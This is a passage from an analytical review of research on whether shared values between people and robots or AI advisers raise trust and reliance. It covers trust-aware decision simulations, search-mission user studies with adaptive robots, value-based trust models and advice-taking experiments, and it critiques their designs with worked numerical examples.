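The person and the robot can differ only in *w*. Neither knows beforehand whether a site contains a threat, so they compare average penalties. If the chance of a threat is *p*, the average penalty is 10 × *w* × *p* for going straight in and 10 × (1 − *w*) for using the vehicle. The vehicle is better when *p* is greater than (1 − *w*)/*w*.

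A person with a safety weight of 0.7 therefore wants the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat is above 3/7, or about 43%. For a robot with a weight of 0.5, the threshold is 100%, so it never recommends the vehicle. If the chance is 60%, for example, the person expects a loss of 4.2 from going straight in and 3 from using the vehicle, and so wants the vehicle. The robot calculates a loss of 3 from going straight in and 5 from using the vehicle, so it recommends going straight in.

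The robot also plans ahead by adding the immediate reward to a discounted estimate of the rewards at later sites, which depend on whether the person still follows its advice. Bhat and colleagues call this a trust-aware Markov decision process, meaning a series of decisions in which the robot tracks the person's trust and takes it into account. In principle, the robot might give advice it rates slightly worse at one site to keep the person's trust for the next. The worked examples here leave out this planning.

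### How trust rises and falls

The person's trust at each site is a number *t* between 0 and 1, drawn at random from a Beta distribution, a probability curve confined to that range. Two numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape, and its average is α/(α + β). After each site, α rises by a fixed step *v*ˢ if the robot's advice succeeded, and β rises by another fixed step *v*ᶠ if it failed.

In an invented example, α and β both start at 5, so average trust, α/(α + β), is 0.50. Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 2 to β. One success raises average trust to 6/11, or about 0.55, while one failure lowers it to 5/12, or about 0.42.

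The trust score comes from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, who chose it to fit earlier findings about trust in machines. Failures usually affect trust more than successes, and trust settles down as experience accumulates. In the model it settles because α and β keep growing, so each new step matters less. If the advice succeeds at a constant rate *r*, trust approaches

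*r* × *v*ˢ / (*r* × *v*ˢ + (1 − *r*) × *v*ᶠ).

With the invented steps of 1 and 2, a robot that succeeds 80% of the time ends up with a trust score of 0.67, and one that succeeds half the time ends up with 0.33.

The rule for judging whether advice succeeded matters most for the question of shared values. Once the person knows whether there was a threat, she uses the weight she gives to safety to calculate the reward each action would have earned her. She counts the advice as a success if the recommended action does at least as well as the other one. She therefore judges the robot by what happened, although it had to base its advice on what was likely.

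### When the person follows the advice

The probability that the person follows the advice is *t* + (1 − *t*) × *q*. With probability *t* she simply does what the robot recommends. Otherwise she decides for herself, and *q* is the probability that her own decision agrees with the advice:

*q* = exp(κ*E*₁) / (exp(κ*E*₁) + exp(κ*E*₂))

*E*₁ is the reward she expects from the recommended action, and *E*₂ is the reward she expects from the other one. The function exp raises *e* (about 2.718) to the given power. When κ is 0 she chooses at random, and higher values make her pick the better option more reliably. The simulation set κ to 1.

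When the robot in the example recommends going straight in at a 0.6 chance of a threat, *E*₁ is −4.2 and *E*₂ is −3, so *q* is about 0.23. She follows the advice 62% of the time if her trust is 0.50, 55% if it drops to 0.42, and 23% if she has no trust. If the robot had recommended the vehicle, she would have followed the advice 77% of the time even without trust, because she already wanted the vehicle. Trust and reliance are therefore separate in the model, and a researcher who only counted how often she followed the advice would overestimate her trust in a robot that shares her priorities.

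### Why mismatch matters more when threats are common

Bhat and colleagues ran the simulation with many combinations of safety weights at two threat levels, with threats at an average of 30% or 70% of sites. The person's trust at the end of the mission fell into four regions, depending on the two weights. Trust could become very low when a cautious person had a risk-taking robot, or the reverse. This drop was larger when threats were common, and trust stayed high even between mismatched partners when threats were rare.

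The success rule explains most of this pattern. If a site is safe, using the vehicle wasted everyone's time, but if there was a threat, the vehicle was worth the delay only for people whose safety weight is above 0.5. So people with weights of 0.55 and 0.95 judge every piece of advice identically, and how close the robot's weight is to theirs has no effect of its own.

The success rates for each pairing follow from these rules if the robot doesn't plan ahead and the drone's scan always correctly indicates whether a site is dangerous. In the simulation, scans typically gave a threat level near 0.1 for safe sites and near 0.9 for dangerous ones. With such scans, a robot with a weight of 0.5 or less never recommends the vehicle, one with a weight between about 0.53 and 0.91 recommends it only where the scan suggests a threat, and one with a weight above 0.91 always recommends it. The first figure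 in each cell is for rare threats (30% of sites) and the second is for common ones (70%).

| Robot's advice | Success with a person above 0.5 | Success with a person below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never use the vehicle | 70%, 30% | 100%, 100% |
| Use it where the scan suggests a threat | 100%, 100% | 70%, 30% |
| Always use it | 30%, 70% | 0%, 0% |

A cautious person working with a risk-taking robot sees it fail at exactly the sites that contain a threat. With the invented steps, her trust settles at 0.54 when threats are rare and the robot is right 70% of the time, and at 0.18 when threats are common and it is right 30% of the time.

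Bhat and colleagues conclude that "value alignment is only necessary for trust when the risks are high". That is too broad, because "risk" here means how often threats occur, and they did not vary how much harm a threat does. The bottom row of the table is also an exception, since someone who cares mostly about time will distrust a robot that always recommends the vehicle, however rare threats are, because its advice delays her at every site.

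### Matched partners who lose trust

Suppose the person and the robot both have a safety weight of 0.9, and the chance of a threat at each site is 0.2. They lose 1 point per site if they use the vehicle and an average of 1.8 if they go straight in. The vehicle is the better choice for both, and the robot recommends it.

But 80% of the sites are safe. At each one, the person sees she would have lost nothing by going straight in, so she counts the advice as a failure. Starting from the invented values above, ten sites, two of them with threats, would bring α to 7 and β to 21, lowering her average trust from 0.50 to 0.25. In the long run it approaches 0.11, although the robot shares her priorities exactly and gives the advice she would have given.

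Bhat and colleagues found this pattern when both partners were extremely risk-averse. Trust was generally very low because the robot seemed overcautious to a person who judged it by outcomes. They suggest that fully aligning a robot with such a person may not be best, and that researchers should look for a middle ground between full alignment and none.

In the example, a robot with compromise priorities would earn more trust by giving the person worse advice. A robot with a safety weight of 0.8 uses the vehicle only when the chance of a threat is above 0.25, so it would recommend going straight in. It would be right at 80% of sites, and her trust would approach 0.67. But over 100 sites, she would lose about 180 points by her own scoring if she followed its advice, compared with 100 if she always used the vehicle. Helping her to judge advice by the odds at the time would avoid this trade-off,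 if people can learn to do so.

People's trust seems to respond to outcomes. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), 45 people searched 100 virtual houses with a drone's advice and rated their trust after each one. Ratings often rose when the advice turned out better than the alternative and fell when it turned out worse. The model predicted the ratings with a typical error of about 13 points out of 100. It was less accurate for "oscillators", whose trust changed rapidly, than for "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust was steadier and generally high, or "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low.

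The 2024 simulation took its starting values and step sizes from these participants, so its trust scores change at a realistic pace. But the earlier experiment did not vary whether the drone shared the participant's priorities, and therefore did not test the part of the model that concerns shared priorities.

### A robot that learns the person's weight

The researchers also simulated a robot that estimates the person's safety weight and adopts the estimate as its own. The robot starts by treating all values as equally likely, then updates its estimate after each of the person's decisions. This method is called Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what someone cares about from what she does.

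The robot learns much more about a person's priorities when she refuses its advice than when she accepts it. Suppose the robot recommends going straight in at a 0.6 chance of a threat, and the person uses the vehicle anyway. Someone with a weight of 0.7 is about 140 times as likely to do this as someone with a weight of 0.3. If her trust is 0.50, someone with a weight of 0.3 is only about 1.6 times as likely to accept the advice as someone with a weight of 0.7, because either may accept out of trust. A robot with a very trusting partner would therefore learn her priorities slowly.

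Bhat and colleagues compared the adaptive robot with one whose weight was fixed at 0.5. People with weights below 0.5 trusted both about equally, since neither had a reason to recommend the vehicle. People with weights above 0.5 lost trust in the fixed robot, especially when threats were common, but kept trusting the adaptive one.

This comparison exaggerates the advantage of the adaptive robot, because a robot with a weight of 0.5 never recommends the vehicle, regardless of the scan result. A fixed robot with a weight of 0.7 would recommend it when the scan suggests a threat, and under the success rule almost everyone with a weight above 0.5 would trust that robot too. For these people, most of the benefit may come from using the drone's information, which doesn't require the robot to learn anything about them.

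### The link the model assumes

In the simulation, advice succeeds when it serves the person's priorities, and success raises trust. A robot with the same priorities tries to serve them, so it will usually earn more trust than one with different priorities. This link follows from how the researchers defined success, so running the simulation more times would add no evidence that real people trust agents with similar values.

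The simulated person also never learns the robot's priorities. She sees only whether its advice worked out for her, so she would trust a robot with opposite priorities just as much if it gave the same advice. The simulation therefore covers only confidence, one of the two routes to cooperation that Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher proposed. It leaves out the other, social trust, which most of the experiments on chatbots and cars were designed to measure.

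The simulation is useful because it yields two predictions that are not obvious and that researchers can test by running the same mission with people. If people judge advice by its outcomes and by their own priorities, a mismatch in priorities should do little harm to trust where threats are rare, and very cautious people should lose trust in equally cautious robots. Bhat and colleagues later ran such a test for the case where threats are common.

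### Models that start from shared values

Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*, define trust as a weighted sum of two parts, one based on an agent's record and the other on knowledge of the agent. Without a record, only the second part remains. They calculate it as the number of values the two parties share minus the number of the truster's values that conflict with the other party's.

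Suppose a person values safety, lawfulness, speed and privacy, and an agent values safety, lawfulness, thoroughness, patience and tidiness. They share two values. One of the person's values, speed, conflicts with the agent's thoroughness and patience, so her trust in the agent is 2 − 1 = 1. Two of the agent's values conflict with hers, so its trust in her is 2 − 2 = 0.

The model also covers an agent that passes part of the task to a third party. A cautious agent gives credit only for values that the person, the agent and the third party all share, while a bold one gives credit for any value the third party shares with either of the others. Both subtract every conflict between values. Whether the agent is cautious or bold can change which third party gets that part of the task.

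Chhogyal and colleagues start from the stated premise that agents should trust each other more if they share more values. Their model shows how to apply this premise but provides no evidence for it. The model assumes that all agents can see each other's values, which was far from true of the five chatbots in the hostage experiment. It also doesn't account for how each party ranks its values, though the researchers suggest comparing rankings as an extension.

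Cruciani, Moretti and Pellizzari (2017), in *Dynamic patterns in similarity-based cooperation*, simulated 50 agents who could join one of two groups or stay alone. Members pooled their wealth and split it equally, and each also received a bonus for every member with similar values, or a penalty if the values differed too much. When agents had no memory, groups grew and shrank erratically, and the larger group became the smaller one in about a third of periods. When agents relied heavily on past experience, this reversal happened in only 5% of periods. Richer agents tended to stay out of the groups, since they had more to lose by sharing.

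Similarity encourages cooperation in this model because the researchers reward agents for it. They write that there is "no possibility for trust to emerge", since the agents don't remember one another as individuals. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that neither this model nor the one by Chhogyal and colleagues was tested on people.

### Language models in place of people

Newer simulations use large language models to play the people, so researchers don't have to write a formula for trust. In *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025) told each agent to attach extreme importance to one of Schwartz's ten values. Pairs of agents then discussed their hobbies or which house to share, and rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5.

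| Values of the two agents | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 4.52 | 4.15 |
| Closely related | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| Neither related nor opposed | 2.90 | 3.62 |
| Opposed | 2.06 | 3.43 |

Trust between the agents fell as their values diverged, although no rule required it. Sakamoto and colleagues conclude that such simulations are a valid way to test theories from social science. But the difference in trust between agents with identical values and agents with opposed values was more than three times as large in English as in Japanese. In the Japanese conversations about hobbies, agents with opposed values trusted each other slightly more than those in the middle category (3.39 against 3.23). The researchers suggest that the differences between languages reflect Japanese culture, but the model also followed instructions less well in Japanese, which may be part of the reason.

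The models have also learned from human writing, which includes the common belief that like-minded people get on. Their ratings may reproduce that belief whether or not it describes how people behave. And an agent that trusts the wrong housemate loses nothing, so its ratings do not reflect a willingness to be vulnerable.

Sakamoto and colleagues checked beforehand that the model could answer Schwartz's questionnaire in line with an assigned value, but answering a questionnaire is easier than expressing a value in conversation. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave language-model agents value profiles based on the World Values Survey, and in nearly half of cases the agents failed from the outset to show their assigned profiles. If that happens in a simulation of trust, two agents that the researchers classify as opposed may not disagree about anything.

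## Search missions in which a robot learns what the person cares about

Simulations assume rules for how people's trust changes, so researchers also had to test how real people respond to a robot with different priorities. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), 54 students searched a virtual town with three versions of a robot adviser. One version learned how much each student cared about safety and adopted that priority as its own. In one experiment, students trusted this robot much more than the two with fixed priorities, probably because those priorities suited few of them. In the other, the fixed priorities suited most students, who trusted all three robots about equally.

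### The mission

The mission was a video-game version of the simulated one. Each student played a soldier who searched 40 sites for gunmen. The screen showed the drone's estimate of the threat, the robot's advice, and the average search time with and without the armoured vehicle. The vehicle took about 15 seconds to deploy, but a student who met a gunman without it lost 5 points of health.

In the second experiment, students had 25 minutes for the mission, and 23 of the 40 sites contained a threat. Using the vehicle at every site would take up 10 of those minutes, while never using it would result in 115 points of damage. The researchers told students to protect the soldier and finish quickly, but let them decide how to balance these goals. Before each mission, students moved a slider to show how much they cared about health compared with time.

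After every site, the students moved another slider to show how much they trusted the robot's recommendations. Each student gave 120 ratings over three missions, which let the researchers track how trust changed with experience.

However, the screen with the trust slider also showed what the robot had recommended, what the student had chosen, and whether there had been a threat. The researchers included these details to help students remember, but they also encouraged students to rate the latest advice by its outcome. A student who had just lost 5 points by following its advice might lower her rating without forming any view of the robot's priorities.

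### Three robots

The robots differed in whether they learned the student's reward weights and whether they used them to choose their advice:

- The non-learner had fixed weights and assumed that the student shared them.
- The non-adaptive learner estimated the student's weights and used them to predict her trust and her choices, but its advice still served its own fixed weights.
- The adaptive learner estimated the student's weights and adopted them.

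The non-adaptive learner is a useful control because it should also have gained some trust if better predictions of a student's reactions were enough to earn it. Every student did one mission with each robot, without knowing which was which, and the researchers rotated the order. They could therefore compare how the same student rated different robots. This avoids the main problem with the pooled ratings in the hostage experiment, where some participants may have rated everything higher than others did.

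The learning robots inferred a student's weights from her choices by the same method as the adaptive robot in the simulation. After every decision, the robot calculated how likely that choice was under each possible safety weight, and raised the probability of the weights that made it likely. It used the average of the resulting distribution as its estimate of her safety weight.

Suppose the robot allows for only two possible weights, 0.3 and 0.7, and assigns them equal probability, so its estimate is 0.5. As in the earlier example, the chance of a threat is 60%, the robot recommends going straight in, and the student's trust is 0.5. If she refuses and uses the vehicle, the estimate rises to almost 0.70, but if she accepts, it falls only to about 0.45.

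The weights describe how a student plays this game and may be a poor guide to what she values elsewhere. For example, a student who protects a virtual soldier at every site may still cycle without a helmet in real life.

### When the robot starts with a good estimate

The first experiment had 30 students. The learning robots started from typical weights, which the researchers estimated from the 2022 experiment by Bhat and colleagues. In that experiment, people searched virtual houses and could earn a bonus of up to $10, depending on their speed and the soldier's health. The estimated weights leaned towards saving health.

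| Experiment 1 | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Trust questionnaire (0 to 100) | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.3 |
| Choices that agreed with the advice (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Performance (0 to 100) | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |

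The only significant difference was that students were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner (p = 0.012). Bhat and colleagues think the starting estimate was so accurate that the adaptive learner had little left to learn. They suggest that its small adjustments may still have made it less predictable, which would explain the difference.

The data support the first explanation fairly well. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about −13 to +1 points for the adaptive learner's advantage over the non-learner on the trust questionnaire, so adapting brought these students very little extra trust, if any.

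The second explanation is more speculative, partly because the researchers did not expect this result and proposed the explanation afterwards. They also compared the robots on seven measures, including workload. If the measures were unrelated, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one significant result even if the robots did not differ. Another possibility is that a few careless choices moved the adaptive learner away from a good estimate. Its lower performance score would fit this, though that difference may also be due to chance (p = 0.14).

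### When the robot starts with no estimate

In the second experiment, with 24 other students, the learning robots began by treating all weights as equally likely.

| Experiment 2 | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Trust questionnaire (0 to 100) | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 |
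| Choices that agreed with the advice (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Performance (0 to 100) | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The adaptive learner did significantly better than both other robots on every measure in the table except performance. Average trust in it was 0.23 higher than in the non-learner (95% confidence interval roughly 0.14 to 0.32). That difference is a little over one standard deviation, about twice the effect of shared goals in the cruise control follow-up. The non-adaptive learner hardly did better than the non-learner, so a robot gained little by learning a student's weights unless it also changed its advice.

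Trust in the two fixed robots was lower after the last site than on average over the mission. In the first experiment, trust in all three robots was higher at the end than on average. Students seem to have revised their opinions as they saw how the advice turned out.

Bhat and colleagues conclude that adopting a person's priorities builds trust when the robot starts without a good estimate of them, and that performance stays the same. A University of Michigan press release, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024), also reports that team performance improved. The paper does not support this, although 24 students are too few to rule out an improvement. The students were less frustrated with the adaptive learner and felt they had performed better with it.

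The performance score combines the percentages of health and time left at the end, weighted by the balance each student chose before the mission. A student who gives health a weight of 0.7 and finishes with 80% of her health and 30% of her time scores 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30, or 65. Bhat and colleagues suggest in their chapter on the simulation that scores differed little because the drone's scans usually gave students enough information to decide well without the robot.

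### What the fixed weights were

The benefit of adapting depends on how badly the fixed weights suit people, but the conference paper never states those weights. It implies that in the first experiment they were close to the students' own. For the second, the best evidence is a shorter report on the same design, *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023). In that report, the researchers also used the uniform starting distribution to set the fixed weights. Its average is 0.5, the weight they gave the fixed robot in the simulation.

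With the simulation's penalties, a robot with a weight of 0.5 never recommends the vehicle. If the game used the same penalties, the fixed robots would have advised students to walk unprotected into all 40 sites, 23 of which contained a threat. Students agreed with the non-learner at about 28 sites on average, so they would have entered at least 11 dangerous sites without the vehicle. That seems reckless for people who mostly cared more about health, so the fixed robots may have recommended the vehicle at some sites. The paper does not report how often each robot recommended it.

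The second experiment compared a robot that learned from each student with robots whose priorities probably suited few students. The first experiment was a fairer test of personalisation because its fixed robots had weights close to a typical student's. The adaptive learner had no advantage in that experiment, so students may have needed a robot with sensible priorities more than one with exactly their own. The simulation is consistent with this, since robots with quite different safety weights often give identical advice.

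A developer who knows what typical users want might gain little from adapting the robot to each one. But these students were similar, and most cared more about health than time. Bhat and colleagues expect personal adaptation to matter more when users are more diverse, and think it may also help in tasks where the two goals are more evenly balanced.

### Comparing the two experiments

Average trust in the non-learner was 0.73 in the first experiment and 0.42 in the second. The robot had worse weights in the second experiment, but these may not explain the whole fall of 0.31, because the researchers did not randomly assign students to the two experiments. The second group may have been more sceptical of robots, or the missions may have differed in some other way.

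Trust in the adaptive learner was 0.72 in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the second group had been much more sceptical in general, they would probably have trusted this robot much less too. The fixed weights are therefore the most likely reason for most of the fall, but the comparison between robots within the second experiment is stronger evidence.

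That comparison may still exaggerate the effect, because each student used all three robots. A student who had just finished a mission with a robot that gave poor advice might have been unusually impressed by good advice from the next one. Rotating the order does not remove this contrast. The researchers could check by comparing only each student's first mission, though this would leave just eight students per robot.

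### Similarity, agreement or competence

The second experiment is good evidence that adopting a student's weights raised her trust. It is much less clear why.

Suppose the drone reports an 80% chance of a threat and a student plans to use the vehicle, but the robot recommends going in without it. There turns out to be a gunman at the site. The student now has three reasons to trust the robot less: it seems to give more weight to saving time than she does, it disagreed with her, and its advice would have got the soldier hurt.

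Bhat and colleagues suggest that agreement led to the higher trust. They say students made very similar choices with all three robots, and only the adaptive learner came to match those choices. If so, the seven extra agreements are poor evidence that students relied on its advice, because a student who ignored every recommendation would also agree most often with the robot whose advice matched her plans.

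The robot's competence is an equally plausible explanation. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) summarises a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, in which a robot's performance had a correlation of 0.60 with trust, compared with 0.45 for the robot's other attributes and 0.27 for the person's ability. Since the trust slider appeared next to the outcome of the latest search, students had good reason to think about performance.

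The direct evidence for similarity is weaker. The researchers did not tell students what the robots' priorities were, and the paper reports no measure of perceived similarity. It also does not report how closely the adaptive learner's estimates matched the balance students chose on the slider before each mission, which could have helped check that the match was real. The slider settings could also show whether trust in the fixed robots was lowest among students whose priorities were furthest from the fixed weights. That pattern would be better evidence that mismatch mattered, although the mismatched advice would also have seemed less competent to those students.

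Researchers could separate similarity from the other explanations by giving students two robots that offer identical advice, and describing one as putting safety first and the other as putting speed first. Any difference in trust would then come from the stated priorities. Yokoi and Nakayachi ran a similar test in their investment game, where both AIs were equally accurate. Sharing a strategy with the AI had no detectable effect on how many decisions students handed over.

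In a task like this, though, a robot's competence depends partly on understanding the person's priorities. Recommending the vehicle at a site with a 40% chance of a threat is good advice for someone with a safety weight of 0.8, but following it would waste time for someone with a weight of 0.5. A robot that misjudges how much a person cares about safety will give her bad advice even if its scans are accurate.

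### High risk and a sample that appears twice

In the simulation, mismatched priorities reduced trust much more when threats were common. Bhat and colleagues present their experiment with people as verifying the simulation's results, but all 24 students faced threats at 57.5% of sites. The experiment therefore supports only the finding that mismatch reduces trust when threats are common. The evidence that mismatch does little harm when threats are rare still comes only from the simulation. The researchers could test this by repeating the mission with threats at, say, eight of the 40 sites.

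The chapter also reports the same user study as the second experiment in the conference paper, not a separate replication. Both describe 24 students with the same average age and number of women, and the results match to two decimal places. The 12 engineering students in the 2023 report are probably among these 24, because they used the same three robots and the researchers said they were still collecting data.

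The evidence that adapting raises trust therefore comes from one group of 24 students, however many publications describe it. If the 12 were part of that group, the researchers looked at their results halfway through, which would raise the chance of a false positive on a single test from 5% to about 8%. That increase hardly matters because the final differences in trust were clear (p < 0.001).

### Later work

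All three robots treat a person's weights as constant, but a student with two minutes left may take risks she would have avoided at the start. *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) used an online study to learn how people's weights change with the situation. It then used another simulation to compare a robot that used these changing weights with one whose weights stayed constant. The first robot earned more trust and performed better, especially in missions that covered a wider range of situations. The researchers set the risk levels to bring out a difference between the robots, and they describe the results as a starting point for a study with people. Bhat's *Publications* page listed no such study in early 2026.

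Bhat and colleagues cite work by Natarajan and colleagues in which users trusted self-driving cars more when the cars kept adapting their driving style to what the users wanted. As in the search missions, this adaptation both makes the car more like its user and gives the user a ride that suits them better.

In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) varied what a robot said about values without making its answers any better. Seventeen people chose keywords for sets of images, heard two robots' answers, and could then change their own. Between rounds, the robots described other pictures. One related them to human experience, such as by saying how wonderful it is to have someone who takes care of you, while the other commented on things like the colours.

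Fourteen of the 17 participants correctly identified the first robot as more aware of values, and they rated it as more loyal. But they did not follow it noticeably more than the other robot. They changed their answer 2.8% of the time when only the first robot disagreed with them, 1.0% when only the other did, and 23% when both did.

This would be weak evidence that students in the search missions responded more to the advice than to the priorities behind it. Participants rarely changed their answers when only one robot disagreed, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. They also had nothing to lose by choosing the wrong keyword, and a robot that talks about human values may not share the listener's.

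## Experiments on whose advice people follow

Students in the search missions agreed most often with the robot that had adopted their priorities, but students who ignored every recommendation would have produced the same result. Other researchers avoid this problem by using what psychologists call the judge–advisor design, in which the participant makes a choice, sees what the AI recommends, and then keeps or changes her choice. If she switches to the AI's option, the advice is probably the reason, so switching measures reliance much better than agreement does.

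Two experiments measured how often people switched their decisions after a machine contradicted them. In both, people were more likely to switch when the machine was similar to them than when it was dissimilar. But the dissimilar machine changed more decisions overall because it contradicted people more often. Neither result shows directly that people trusted the similar machine more.

Asking people to decide before they see the advice probably makes them rely on it less. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, list this among the methods researchers have tried for reducing overreliance on AI. It should affect reliance on similar and dissimilar advisers alike, so it is a bigger problem for estimating how much people rely on AI than for comparing one AI with another.

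### Deciding who gets a kidney

Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, gave participants ethical dilemmas about allocating kidneys. They randomly assigned participants to receive no recommendations, recommendations from an AI with ethical values similar to their own, or recommendations from an AI with dissimilar values. The dissimilar AI had a larger overall effect on decisions. But when the AI disagreed with them, participants were more likely to switch if its values were similar to theirs.

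These results are compatible because an AI's overall influence depends on both how often it contradicts a person and how often it persuades her when it does. The following figures are invented.

| Out of 100 decisions | Similar AI | Dissimilar AI |
|---|---|---|
| Times the AI contradicts the person | 10 | 50 |
| Share of those times that she switches | 40% | 20% |
| Decisions changed | 4 | 10 |

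A hospital that wants to know how far an AI would change its allocations needs the bottom row. The middle row is more useful for studying trust, because a person who already agrees with the advice takes no extra risk by following it.

Even the middle row can mislead, because the two AIs contradict people on different kinds of dilemmas. An AI with nearly the same values as a person will contradict her mainly on dilemmas that are close calls for her, where a small difference in values is enough to change the answer. An AI with very different values will also contradict her on dilemmas that are clear to her, where she is harder to persuade.

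This could produce the whole pattern in the table. Suppose the similar AI contradicts her on only 10 decisions, all close calls, while the dissimilar AI contradicts her on 10 close calls and 40 clear cases. Suppose she switches on 40% of close calls and 15% of clear cases, whichever AI is advising her. She then changes 4 of 10 decisions (40%) for the similar AI. For the dissimilar AI, she changes 4 close calls and 6 clear cases out of 50 decisions (20%). The similar AI therefore appears twice as persuasive even though she treats both AIs the same way.

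To rule this out, an analysis has to compare participants who faced the same dilemma, made the same first choice and saw the same opposing recommendation, so that only the AI's earlier recommendations differed. If participants whose AI had usually agreed with them switched more often, the likely reason would be what they had learned about the AI.

Narayanan and colleagues also conclude that the similar AI was more persuasive because its recommendations displayed similar ethical values, not because participants perceived it as similar. This is a problem for the surveys and the hostage experiment, whose evidence is almost entirely about perceived similarity. It also suggests that customers would rely little more on a company's AI if the company merely told them that it shares their values. But the finding also fits the close-call explanation, which requires only that the AI's recommendations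 resemble the participant's choices, whatever she thinks of the AI.

The researchers describe their analysis of value similarity and trust as preliminary, so the experiment is mainly evidence about reliance. It is also hard to say what participants risk by following the advice, because their own kidneys are not at stake and an ethical dilemma has no known correct answer that could later show they were wrong to follow it.

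### Machines that make human mistakes

*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) found the same reversal in tasks that have right answers and little to do with values. Participants judged whether a person in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to see their date again.

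The researchers first had 305 people answer 50 questions on one of these tasks without help, to find out which questions people get wrong. They then built artificial advisers by taking the correct answers and reversing some of them. A "human-like" adviser was wrong only on the questions people found hardest, an "anti-human-like" adviser was wrong only on the easiest ones, and a third kind was wrong at random. Within each task, the researchers made one set of the three advisers as accurate as the majority vote of the people tested (60% to 76%) and another set 84% accurate, so the advisers in a set differed only in which questions they got wrong.

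Another 596 people then answered 50 questions. For each question, they gave a first answer, saw the advice, and gave a final answer. After each of the first 25 questions, they learned whether they and the adviser had been right. For the other 25, they received no feedback but gained $0.10 for every correct answer and lost $0.10 for every wrong one. Unlike the kidney dilemmas, this task put real money at stake, though very little.

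| | Human-like | Random | Anti-human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice contradicted the first answer | 26% | 44% | 57% |
| Participant switched when contradicted | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Net rise in agreement with the adviser (percentage points) | 10 | 13 | 14 |

The bottom row accounts for the roughly 1% of decisions in which a participant dropped an answer that the adviser had confirmed. The differences between human-like and anti-human-like advisers are statistically significant in every row. People were 17 percentage points more likely to give way to a human-like adviser than to an anti-human-like one, but the human-like adviser's overall influence was only about 5 points lower.

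The human-like adviser resembled people in general, not the individual participant, so someone unusually good at guessing ages may have found it quite unlike herself. Still, participants' opinions followed the same pattern as in experiments on values. They rated the human-like adviser 0.4 points more useful and 0.6 points more predictable than the anti-human-like one on five-point scales, and thought it was right 6 percentage points more often, although the two were equally accurate. The students in Yokoi and Nakayachi's investment game made a similar mistake when they judged the AI that shared their strategy to be more capable.

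Most of the difference in perceived usefulness and accuracy arose because participants rated the anti-human-like adviser poorly. The human-like adviser did not score significantly higher than the random one on either measure. People may lose respect for a machine that makes obvious mistakes, such as classifying someone who is clearly a pensioner as a teenager. If so, some of the apparent preference for similar agents is a dislike of agents that make absurd mistakes, which an AI could avoid without resembling its user in any other way.

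The difficulty of the questions is a problem here too. A human-like adviser tends to side with the majority, so it often contradicts people who made a mistake on an easy question, or who got a hard one right but may not be sure of it. An anti-human-like adviser contradicts people on easy questions they have answered correctly, where they have good reason to keep their answers. The researchers' statistical model allows some questions to produce more switching than others, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the two advisers may contradict different people on the same question.

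Their figures for correct and incorrect advice suggest that this matters. In the regression, participants followed correct opposing advice about 47% of the time when it came from a human-like adviser and 36% when it came from an anti-human-like one. For incorrect advice, the figures were 34% and 12%. The human-like adviser's advantage was therefore about 11 percentage points when the advice was correct and 22 when it was wrong. Trust in a familiar style of thinking could explain the larger gap, but so could the fact that the human-like adviser's errors fell on questions where nobody was very sure of the answer.

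The design allows a cleaner comparison using only the 34 questions that both the human-like and anti-human-like advisers answer correctly. Each adviser is 84% accurate, so it is wrong on 8 of the 50 questions, and the two are wrong on different ones. Participants who first give the same wrong answer to one of the 34 questions get the same advice from either adviser, so only the adviser's record on other questions differs. If they switch to the correct answer more often when the human-like adviser gives it, that would be good evidence that people rely more on a machine whose mistakes resemble human ones.

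Accuracy mattered about as much as similarity. In the regression that included both, participants who disagreed with an adviser followed it about 18 percentage points more often if it came from the set with 84% accuracy rather than the less accurate set, and about 15 points more often if it was human-like rather than anti-human-like. Twyman and colleagues also found separate effects of accuracy and shared opinions when students took advice from people. In an exploratory analysis, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants' accuracy improved slightly more with the anti-human-like advisers, which gave correct answers to the questions that people got wrong, though participants followed them less often.

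### Choosing between two advisers

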